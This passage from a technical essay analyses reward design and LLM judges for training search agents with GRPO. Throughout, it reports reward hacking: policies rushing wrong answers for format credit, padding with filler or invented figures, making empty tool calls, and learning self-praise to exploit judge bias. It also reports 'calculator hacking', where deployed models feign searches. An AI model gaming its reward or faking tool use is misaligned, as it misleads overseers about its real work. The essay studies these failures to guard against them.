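Report B has clearly better content, but report A gets the higher reward, so GRPO would reinforce A if these were the only two attempts.

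Half of the format term rewards putting the report inside answer tags, because the program can't find it otherwise. The other half rewards written reasoning, inline citations and at least one valid tool call. Report B lost 0.2 because it left out the reasoning.

The search term is the number of valid tool calls divided by six, capped at 1. It rewards the policy for searching even when it could satisfy the rubric from memory. But the program only counts the calls, so six identical queries score as high as six useful ones.

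The citation term combines a judge's verdict on each claim (60%) with a check of how the report uses citations (40%). The judge gives full marks to any uncited sentence that needs no source, such as a transition. Adding as many transitions as there are claims can therefore raise the judge's average score from 0.6 to 0.8.

How much each term matters depends on its weight and on how much it varies between attempts. If every attempt has perfect format, the format term cancels out. If the attempts differ little in content but a lot in the number of searches, the search term may decide which ones GRPO reinforces. Going from three calls to six adds 0.05 to the total, as much as raising the rubric score by 0.1. Zhu and colleagues kept the weights fixed when they compared rubrics, so their comparison doesn't show what the smaller terms contribute.

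### How a small term takes over

The problem is worst on hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and correct format earns another 0.1. If all four attempts at a question are wrong but two are in the correct format, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two correct answers and two wrong ones would produce the same advantages.

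Lowering the format reward to 0.01 would barely help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the change. Without that division, a format reward of 0.1 would give advantages of only ±0.05, compared with ±0.5 for two real successes.

A developer can also gate the format term, adding it to the score only if the answer is correct. All four failed attempts then score 0, so they produce no update. If all four answers are correct but only two have the right format, the format term still determines the advantages, though only by ranking some correct answers above others.

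In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs while training a search agent for Chinese medical questions. They first fine-tuned Tongyi DeepResearch, a model with 30 billion parameters (about 3 billion active per token), on example trajectories. They then trained it with a version of GRPO that includes several changes from DAPO, using eight attempts per question and Qwen3-Plus as the judge.

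When they added the format score to the correctness score, format improved steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear upward trend. Lin and colleagues explain that the policy learned to force out an answer before its context ran out, even a wrong one, to collect the format reward. They replaced the sum with a gated reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if the answer is correct and in the right format} \\ 0.8 & \text{if the answer is correct but in the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

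With this reward, both scores rose. This fits the arithmetic, but the evidence is two training curves. Lin and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the model trained on the added reward, so it is unclear how much worse that model would have been in use.

### When a format reward helps

An earlier study was more favourable to format rewards. Search-R1 originally had none. In a follow-up, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added one without a gate. A wrong answer in the right format earned λ, and a correct answer in the wrong format earned 1 − λ. They set λ to 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. These are the average exact-match scores on the seven question-answering benchmarks:

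| Qwen2.5 model | PPO, correctness only | PPO, with format | GRPO, correctness only | GRPO, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.312 | 0.382 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.350 | 0.420 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 14B base | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.491 |
| 14B instruct | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

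The format reward lowered the score in four of these twelve comparisons, although Jin and colleagues write that it consistently improves performance. The three largest gains, of 0.070 to 0.086, were all in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. One was the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, whose reward had collapsed in the original Search-R1 experiments. The smaller differences could be noise.

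A base model has more to gain from a format reward because a query with a missing tag never reaches the search engine. The policy then gets no documents, rarely answers correctly and has little to learn from. A format reward helps it learn the correct format, even in groups where every answer is wrong. The model in QuarkMedSearch had already learned the format from example trajectories, so it had little left to learn from the format reward.

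The tasks also differ. The Search-R1 models answer fairly short questions and lose little by stopping early. QuarkMedSearch's questions can take dozens of tool calls, so a policy that answers early to get the format reward skips most of the search. These differences explain much of the disagreement, but not why both instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter models improved while both 7-billion-parameter ones got worse.

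A strict gate can also remove a useful signal. Xu and colleagues' penalties kept their F1-trained policy answering because the penalties applied to failed attempts. A developer could therefore add a format gate only once the policy uses its tools reliably, or teach the format with example trajectories and use a gate from the start.

### Extra credit for finding the answer

Jin and colleagues also tested a reward for retrieval. If the final answer was wrong but a retrieved passage contained the reference answer word for word, the attempt earned another 0.1. They tried this on the two smaller base models:

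| Qwen2.5 model | Algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B base | GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B base | PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B base | GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Raising the retrieval reward further made the 7-billion-parameter model worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the reward for correct answers already trains the model to search well, because a search that finds the right document usually leads to a correct answer.

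Several later methods did benefit from rewarding searches, but this only partly conflicts with Jin and colleagues' result. Their reward, like ReSeek's, compares the passages with the final answer, so it can miss useful intermediate documents. It also applies to the whole attempt. If one of four failed attempts finds the answer but misreads it, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +1.73 and reinforces the misreading along with the search. ECA credits only the search and the reasoning before it, and CW-GRPO only redistributes credit within successful attempts. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this bonus but weak evidence against step rewards in general.

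### Bonuses for using tools

A policy can also learn how often to search from a reward for correct answers. Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model with four search engines and no bonus for each search. When the engine returned random passages, the policy soon stopped using it. With BM25, an older keyword-matching method, the policy searched more and more often to make up for poor results. With a stronger engine, it searched a moderate number of times. A bonus for each search would have encouraged the policy that received random passages to keep searching.

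A search bonus makes more sense when the main reward gives the same score to a looked-up fact and a remembered one, as most rubrics do. Even then, the bonus only rewards the policy for calling the search tool, so it may be another way of encouraging searches done for show.

Commercial models sometimes make such empty calls. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's models, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They class it as a form of reward hacking and say it first appeared with GPT-5.1. In the ChatGPT conversations they examined, it occurred in about 11 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and about 35 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among its tests for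 deceptive behaviour.

These observations illustrate why counting tool calls is a poor measure of research, though they don't establish which reward, if any, caused the behaviour. A count would give a browser call that adds two numbers the same credit as one that finds a ruling. A developer could instead count only calls that return a document the report later cites for a supported claim. This would be harder to exploit, but would give no credit for a sensible search that finds nothing.

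### Length and cost

Reward terms for length and resource use discourage needless searches and keep the policy within its context limit. Context-1's reward drops by up to 0.5 for very long attempts, and SLATE adds a small bonus for answering early.

These terms can also dominate the reward. Suppose each search subtracts 0.01 and four failed attempts used 2, 4, 4 and 6 searches. Their rewards are −0.02, −0.04, −0.04 and −0.06, so their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO then reinforces the attempt that used the fewest searches, on a question that probably needed more. If the penalty applies only when the answer is correct, the policy still learns to prefer the shorter of two successful searches, but a group in which every attempt fails has no effect.

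A separate term for length or cost may be unnecessary. QuarkMedSearch's reward has neither, yet responses became shorter during reinforcement learning while the reward rose. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, the average number of tool calls used to reach a correct answer fell from 28.1 to 24.0, and the share of questions the agent finished within its limits rose from 67.6% to 72.5%. A likely reason is that an attempt that reaches the context limit usually earns nothing, so the correctness reward already penalises wasted searches. Lin and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct trajectory for each question. But the context limit doesn't reflect the price of a search, so a developer who pays for each query may still want a cost term.

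### Adding, gating and multiplying

Rubric scores are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so a gate needs a threshold. Another option is to multiply the terms. If *q* is the rubric score and *f* is 1 for correct format and 0 otherwise, adding the terms might give 0.8*q* + 0.2*f*, and multiplying them might give *q*(0.8 + 0.2*f*). The gated version below adds the format reward only if *q* is at least 0.5.

| Report | *q* | *f* | Added | Gated | Multiplied |
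|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor, right format | 0.10 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Slightly better, wrong format | 0.14 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Good, right format | 0.70 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Slightly better, wrong format | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If a group contains only the first two kinds of report, the added reward reinforces the worse one, while the gated and multiplied rewards reinforce the better one. Among the good reports, all three designs give the well-formatted one a higher score, and a small loss of content there may be acceptable for the sake of readable output.

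A gate makes the reward jump at a threshold. A well-formatted report with a rubric score of 0.49 earns 0.39, while one with a score of 0.51 earns 0.61, so a small error by the judge can change the reward a lot. Multiplication avoids the jump, but when several terms can each fall to zero, one wrong verdict can make the reward zero.

DeepRubric's citation term multiplies the share of cited identifiers that belong to retrieved documents by the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful. The product scales the credit for having enough citations and spreading them through the report. If half of the identifiers are invented, the report loses at least half of its citation reward, however well it spreads its citations.

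### Gating without a reference answer

The check for invented identifiers needs no reference answer, so a developer could use it to gate the whole reward. Programs can also check that the output is readable and that quoted passages occur in their sources. These checks take little compute, and persuasive writing doesn't affect their results. But a report can pass them all and still be wrong, so the other reward terms also need a gate that depends on content.

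The rubric score could serve as the gate for the other rewards, but a fixed threshold is hard to choose because some questions are much harder than others. The developer could instead add the format, search and cost terms only for attempts whose rubric scores are above their group's average. This suits GRPO, which already compares attempts at the same question, and it prevents a poor report from outscoring a better one through neat formatting. If every report in the group is bad, though, the gate still rewards the least bad ones.

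A gate could also depend on the evidence, with a judge checking whether the retrieved documents are sufficient to answer the question, as in the first stage of EviBack, and whether the report contradicts them. Lin and colleagues applied a strict rule of this kind when they selected long example trajectories, giving a factual-accuracy score of 0 for any factual error, but they didn't use it as a reward in reinforcement learning. A gate based on that rule would also need to require a minimum level of coverage, because a report could avoid errors by saying almost nothing.

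None of these gates is as reliable as a known correct answer, and CaRR lost accuracy when wrong answers could earn citation credit. A developer could therefore keep some questions with known answers in the training set, gate their rewards on correctness, and use a rubric for the open ones.

Lin and colleagues have some evidence that search skills carry over between short-answer tasks and long reports. They trained one model on a mix of short-answer search examples and long medical reports, and another without the search examples. Medical experts preferred the first model's reports in 48.9% of comparisons and the second model's in 27.7%. Lin and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the comparison tests the mix of training examples, not the gated reward by itself.

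## How often the judges are wrong

A judge's mistakes cause errors in any reward that depends on it, whether the reward uses the verdict as a score or as a gate. Researchers can count these mistakes before training by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on a fixed set of examples. Most of the evidence concerns relevance, where the verdicts can be compared with TREC's human grades.

### Single documents and whole systems

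Bing has used language models, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline quality measurements since late 2022. Thomas and colleagues, the Bing researchers whose method UMBRELA reproduces, tested the models on a TREC collection from 2004. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), the models performed about as well as TREC's assessors and much better than crowd workers. But the human grades for that collection had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

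Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, reduced this risk by using fresh questions from Bing's logs for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs (a run is one system's ranked lists for all the questions). For 27 questions, assessors from NIST, the American standards institute that organises TREC, graded the pooled passages. UMBRELA, using GPT-4o, graded the same passages separately. These are the average numbers of passages per question:

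| Grade | Assessors | UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing to do with the question) | 172 | 108 |
| 1 (related, but no answer) | 73 | 115 |
| 2 (some answer) | 57 | 77 |
| 3 (dedicated to the question) | 27 | 33 |

If grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, the assessors accepted 84 passages per question and UMBRELA accepted 110. They gave similar numbers of 3s, but often to different passages. Of the roughly 890 passages that UMBRELA graded 3, the assessors graded 263 a 3 and 384 a 2. These differences in grading would affect a reward based on nDCG.

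Some disagreements come from reading the question differently. One question asked how to dispose of electronic devices, and UMBRELA gave full marks to a passage about recycling batteries and light bulbs that the assessor considered irrelevant. For another question, about cancer on "the east coast", an assessor gave a 3 to a passage about people of Eastern European descent, and UMBRELA sensibly gave it a 0. No two assessors graded the same question, so the study doesn't show how often people would have disagreed with each other.

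To compare rankings of systems, Upadhyay and colleagues used Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They computed it once from each run's average score and once for each question separately:

| Measure | τ for average scores | τ for single questions, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
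| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

If there are no ties, the judge and the assessors disagree about which system is better in 5.5% of pairs when τ is 0.890, and in 22% when τ is 0.553. The average scores agree better because a grade that unfairly helps a system on one question tends to be offset by a grade that hurts it on another. With only a third of the questions, τ for the average nDCG@20 fell from 0.890 to 0.768.

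Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA can replace human assessors for comparing whole runs. The judge's task is harder in reinforcement learning, because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. The single-question column is therefore closer to what matters in training, but it may still overstate how well the judge would do there. The 77 runs came from very different systems, whereas the attempts in a GRPO group come from one policy and are harder to tell apart.

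### The best systems are the hardest to rank

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that weak systems inflate the overall τ because any judge can recognise them. Among the 20 systems that the assessors rated highest, τ was 0.51, so the judge ordered about 24% of the pairs differently from the assessors. As a policy improves, more of its attempts will be close in quality, as these systems were.

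TREC repeated the comparison in 2025 with longer questions of several sentences. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, replaced GPT-4o with a group of models that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. They again found that the automatic grades ranked whole runs much as the assessors did, with more disagreement on single questions. But the newer models still didn't rank the best runs reliably. For the top ten, the published nDCG@30 scores from the models and the assessors put 11 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders, a τ of 0.51 again. Some of these runs were almost tied, and the assessors covered only 22 questions, so part of the disagreement is noise.

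Clarke and Dietz also entered a run designed to exploit the judge. They collected the top documents from 15 preliminary runs, graded them with GPT-4o, and ranked the best ones by having GPT-4o compare them in pairs. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades but 28th under the assessors'.

They then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results. The reordering improved the systems by the assessors' standards too, so the grades do contain information about relevance. But UMBRELA's scores greatly overstated the improvement. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG with UMBRELA's grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors' grades. Among the top 20 systems, τ fell to 0.44. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means that UMBRELA and the assessors ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders, although five systems are too few for a precise estimate.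 The simulation didn't involve training a model, but it shows how far a judge's scores can diverge from human scores when a system uses the judge's scores to select documents.

### What judges tend to favour

An LLM judge and an LLM-based ranker do nearly the same job, so they may make the same mistakes. Balog and colleagues tested this in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) and found, as quoted by Clarke and Dietz, "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers". They found no such bias towards text written by a language model. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded documents rewritten by a language model no higher than the originals, but this result covers only one combination of rewriter and judge.

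*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) reports that rerankers used as judges similarly favour results from their own model and from others in the same family. A developer who uses a reranker to select documents should therefore not use a related model to grade them.

People can also write documents to deceive a judge. Clarke and Dietz cite experiments by Alaofi and colleagues in which text planted in irrelevant documents led language models to label them relevant. In keyword stuffing, a simple version of this attack, a page repeats the words of a likely question without answering it. A search agent chooses its queries and which results to return, so if stuffed pages get high grades, training will favour the queries and choices that lead to them.

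Adding a second LLM judge may not expose these errors, because two judges can agree when they share a bias. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) cites a paper by Fröbe and colleagues that, according to its title, found that LLM assessors agree more with one another than with people.

### Why 80% agreement can be poor

Suppose that 10 of 100 documents are relevant, and a judge accepts 80% of the relevant documents and 20% of the irrelevant ones. It accepts 8 relevant documents and 18 irrelevant ones, so only 8 of the 26 it accepts are relevant. The judge is still right about 80 of the 100 documents, but a judge that rejected everything would be right about 90 of them.

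Cohen's κ corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> that two graders would reach by chance if each accepted documents at its usual rate:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The same judge looks very different depending on how many of the documents are relevant:

| Relevant documents in 100 | Accepted | Share of accepted documents that are relevant | Agreement | κ |
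|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 31% | 80% | 0.35 |
| 25 | 35 | 57% | 80% | 0.53 |
| 50 | 50 | 80% | 80% | 0.60 |

When relevant documents are rare, wrong acceptances reduce a judge's precision (the share of accepted documents that are relevant) more than wrong rejections do. The judge in the first row has a precision of 31%. If it accepted every relevant document, its precision would rise only to 36%. If it instead accepted 5% of the irrelevant documents rather than 20%, its precision would rise to 64%.

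Real judges show the same gap between agreement and κ. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge for a TREC task on helping readers assess the trustworthiness of news. The judge agreed with human assessors on 86.7% of its verdicts, but κ was only 0.50 because chance would have produced about 73% agreement. Interpreting Chroma's figure of over 80% and CW-GRPO's figure of about 96% on 97 search rounds also requires knowing the proportion of good cases.

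Upadhyay and colleagues describe UMBRELA's κ on five older TREC collections as "fair" agreement. On the 2019 collection, the judge gave a 0 to many documents that people had graded 3, so it isn't always lenient. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests programs that grade passages and reports a κ of 0.53 on the 2021 collection.

The usefulness of a judge's grades also depends on the measure computed from them. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested LLM judges on a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese and found that they leaned towards positive grades. Their grades still ranked search systems adequately by nDCG@10 and by a measure based on the position of the first relevant document, but not by precision or recall over the first ten documents. Wrong acceptances are a plausible cause, because relevant documents are often scarce in specialised fields. A precision or recall reward computed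 from a judge's grades may therefore be unreliable in such fields.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Judges also make mistakes when they check a report against individual criteria. For TREC 2025, NIST assessors edited lists of facts that a good answer should contain. The assessors and GPT-4.1 then separately checked which essential facts each of 20 runs fully stated. In the scores that Upadhyay and colleagues published, the average is 0.25 from the assessors and 0.34 from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored all 20 runs higher than the assessors did.

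GPT-4.1 was more lenient towards one run than another, raising the first run's score from 0.30 to 0.46 and the second's from 0.27 to 0.31. This widened the gap between them from 0.03 to 0.15. Equal leniency towards every attempt would cancel out in GRPO.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, trained a 4-billion-parameter judge called Search-Gen-V to check answers against a rubric with little enough compute for use in training. It classifies each block of an answer as supporting a criterion fully, partly or not at all. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used reinforcement learning to bring its verdicts closer to Gemini's.

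Only 9.8% of the original training labels were "support", 5.5% were "partially support", and 84.7% were "not support". A judge that always answered "not support" would be right 85% of the time. Ma and colleagues therefore measure F1 separately for each label and average the results, which would give that lazy judge only about 0.31. They report these scores:

| Judge | Criteria on TREC answers | Criteria on long research reports | Short answers that exact match misjudged |
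|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Search-Gen-V, 4 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

On long answers, training a small model closed most of the gap between it and a model almost 60 times larger, but on short answers it closed less than half. Even the larger model scored only 0.61 on research reports.

These scores measure agreement with Gemini's verdicts, which were used as the correct labels. People reviewed 537 cases where Gemini and Qwen3-235B disagreed, and preferred Gemini's verdict in 281, Qwen's in 225 and neither in 31. Some of Search-Gen-V's apparent errors may therefore be Gemini's.

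For short answers with a known reference, the best method was to accept every exact match and use Search-Gen-V to judge only the rest. On the full HotpotQA test, this scored 0.94, compared with 0.82 for exact match alone, 0.80 for Qwen3-235B alone and 0.77 for Search-Gen-V alone. The combination differs from Search-Gen-V only on answers that match the reference exactly, so Search-Gen-V must have wrongly rejected many of those. Qwen3-4B without the special training scored 0.93 in the same combination, so the training added little. Ma and colleagues had not yet used Search-Gen-V as a reward, so they don't show whether its better F1 leads to a better policy.

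### Judging whole reports

A judge can also compare complete reports without a rubric. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from two existing sets of research questions. They collected reports from 19 families of agents and models and scored them with the original benchmarks' rubrics, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini as judges. They formed groups of two, three or four reports on the same question. To make the comparison difficult, they kept only groups whose reports had similar scores and differed in length by no more than 10%, not counting web addresses.

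Three annotators with doctoral training ranked each group independently. Their initial agreement was 63%, rising to about 85% after discussion, and Liu and colleagues dropped the cases that remained unresolved. The final set has 331 groups and 866 reports. The table gives the percentage of groups in which a model found the best report:

| Model | Two reports | Three reports | Four reports |
|---|---|---|---|
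| Random choice | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0 | 62.3 | 54.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 68.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

On pairs of reports, the large language models did clearly better than Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model like WebGPT's. The ranking among the language models is less certain. There are only 33 groups of four reports, and Gemini and Qwen did better with three reports than with two, so the sets probably differ in difficulty. GPT-4.1 had also scored some of the reports early in the test's development, which may have helped it.

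Comparing reports worked much better than scoring them one at a time. Qwen3-235B Instruct found the better report in 81.3% of pairs when it saw both, but in 52.5% when it scored them separately. Across models, scoring separately lowered accuracy on pairs by about 25 points on average. The models often gave both reports the same score, 80 or 85, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. In GRPO, a tie would be less harmful than scoring the worse attempt higher, because a tie favours neither attempt.

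For documents, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) likewise found that direct comparisons matched human labels best. But comparing every pair takes many judgments, since a group of eight attempts contains 28 pairs. Changing the order of the reports also moved accuracy by as much as seven points, so a careful developer would run each comparison in both orders, for a total of 56.

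Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong judgements by hand:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge used different criteria from the rubric | 63.5% | It rewarded recent sources when the rubric asked mainly why one training method works better than another |
| The judge lacked knowledge | 7.7% | It called a Chinese film's real box-office total fabricated after misreading the unit |
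| The judge overlooked poor sourcing | 7.7% | It preferred a report with precise figures and no references to one with 40 references |
| The judge was swayed by structure or length | 7.7% | It preferred diagrams, headings and code to a shorter report that cited the official specification |
| The judge gave no reasoning | 13.5% | All seven cases came from Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The largest category of errors is partly a result of the test's design, because the judges never saw the rubric that determined the right answer. It still supports giving a judge explicit criteria. All three judges made this kind of error at about the same rate, so a vote among them would not remove it. A vote could help with gaps in knowledge, which occurred mostly in Qwen3-235B, and with the preference for structure, which occurred mostly in DeepSeek-V3.

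### Which errors a policy can learn

An error rate alone doesn't determine how much harm a judge does in training. Suppose every attempt is either good or bad. The judge accepts good attempts with probability *t*, the true-positive rate, and bad ones with probability *f*, the false-positive rate. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, the expected difference between a good attempt and a bad one is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{bad}] = t - f$$

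If a judge accepts good attempts with probability *t* and bad ones with probability *f*, the difference *t* − *f* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.6 for a judge with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2. Given one good attempt and one bad one, the second judge ranks them correctly 64% of the time, ties them 32% of the time and reverses them 4% of the time. If the errors are random, they cancel out over many attempts, so training still moves in the right direction but needs more data. If *t* equals *f*, the reward contains no information about which attempts are good.

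Random errors stop being harmless when the policy controls how many judgments the judge makes. In the example with 100 documents, a policy rewarded for the number of accepted documents would earn 8 points on average by returning the 10 relevant ones, and 18 by returning the 90 irrelevant ones. Search-Gen-V has a similar weakness because it keeps the best verdict from any block of the report. If the judge wrongly found support in 2% of blocks, independently of one another, an unmet criterion would pass about 10% of the time in a report of five blocks and 33% of the time in a report of 20. The policy could therefore raise its reward by writing longer reports.

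The most dangerous errors are those the policy can trigger through what it writes. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good reports, 60% of bad reports that contain precise, invented figures, and 20% of other bad reports. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, adding invented figures to a bad report raises its expected reward by 0.4. Replacing those figures with real research would add only another 0.2 and take much more work.

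A test on fixed data can easily miss this. If only 5% of the bad reports in the test contain invented figures, they raise the overall false-positive rate only from 20% to 22%. But the reward for inventing figures is large, so training would make such reports more common.

Some errors affect only one question. A judge that counts batteries as electronic devices will repeatedly reward documents about batteries for that question. The policy can learn this, but it will gain little reward from it on other questions. By contrast, a judge's preference for precise figures or a confident tone affects almost every question.

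### What a calibration set must contain

Before using a judge as a reward, a developer needs to test it on a calibration set, which is a collection of human-judged examples of the task it will perform. The set should include many borderline documents, such as those between grades 1 and 2 on UMBRELA's scale if the reward counts only grades 2 and above as relevant. Obvious cases raise the judge's agreement with humans without testing the decisions that separate attempts in a GRPO group. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) suggests that the model could decide the cases it is confident about and people could decide the rest. The calibration set still needs some of the confident cases, because the judge may be confident but wrong about a keyword-stuffed page.

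The examples used to test a judge should come from the policy being trained, including several attempts at the same question. Reports by other models have different faults, and a judge that recognises those faults may miss the policy's. The developer can add copies of real outputs altered with invented figures, repeated query words or padding, and measure the false-positive rate for each alteration. At least two people should grade part of the set independently. If they agree only 63% of the time, as the annotators of DeepResearch RewardBench did at first, a judge's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence of an error.

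*Dear Algo* (2026) argues that validation of a judge covers only the particular combination of model, prompt, rubric, scale and threshold tested, and that good agreement at one threshold doesn't establish that another will work. A developer who moves the threshold from 2 to 3, or switches to a cheaper model, has to measure agreement again.

The set must also contain enough of each type of case. In a random sample of 100 documents with 10 relevant ones, a judge that accepts 8 of the 10 has a measured true-positive rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. With 100 relevant documents, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. The developer should include extra relevant documents, then use the real proportion of relevant documents to work out how many accepted ones will be relevant. After Ma and colleagues rebalanced their training data, "support" labels made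 up 28% of it. At that proportion, 61% of the cases accepted by the judge in the earlier example would be correct, compared with about 31% at the original 10%.

Even if a judge rejects all 100 keyword-stuffed documents in a test, its true error rate on such documents could still be about 3%. Context-1's training used 1,024 attempts per step. If each attempt returned one such document, a judge with that error rate would wrongly reward about 30 of them in every step.

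## What happens when a model is trained against its judge

A calibration set measures a judge's errors on outputs produced before training. Training then changes the outputs in whatever direction raises the score. A judge that makes few errors at the start can therefore make many more later, even though the judge hasn't changed.

### How training finds a bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for an output *y* to a question *x* as true quality plus bias plus noise:

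$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Over many updates the noise cancels out, but bias raises the score every time the output has a certain feature.

Suppose four attempts at a question have true qualities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The two weaker attempts include self-praise, which raises the judge's score by 0.2 more than it should. The scores are then 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, so GRPO gives the better attempts an advantage of −1 and the worse ones +1. If the same happens on most questions, the policy learns to include self-praise. Reward hacking here means that the judge's average bias grows during training while the average true quality stays level or falls.

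True quality often rises at first, because a policy that starts out poor can raise its score by writing better answers. Once further improvement becomes hard, the easiest way left to score higher may be to add a feature that the judge overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 by treating one model's scores as true quality and comparing them with a learned reward throughout training. True quality rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

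A judge can reward features that don't resemble good work. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges can approve even outputs with almost no content.

In ordinary training, nobody knows which biases a judge has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues added known ones. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer, and a second copy added a 0.5 bonus if the answer contained a chosen feature. Comparing the scores with and without the bonus shows when the policy starts to exploit the bonus.

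Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations they tried:

| Data | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
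| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers contained the feature during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a value below 1 means it was more common in bad answers. On both data sets, hacking began later when the ratio was lower, presumably because training on true quality discourages a feature that mostly accompanies bad answers. In the two combinations without hacking, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover. Because hacking can begin late, a developer who sees none after 100 steps can't conclude that the judge is safe to use for 500.

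The damage also appeared outside training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Real biases are less clear-cut than these, and the score without the bonus still includes Qwen3.5-27B's own biases. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hacking starts than of how common it is.

### Judges that reason

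In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to exploit, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their design was like Gao's. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard and had it score answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to predict these scores. Some of these smaller judges gave only a score, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to reason by imitating gpt-oss-120b, then improved through reinforcement learning.

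These judges then trained policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps. The policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from almost every judge that trained them. What gpt-oss-120b thought of the same policies varied much more. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha, times 100) and the result of training against it:

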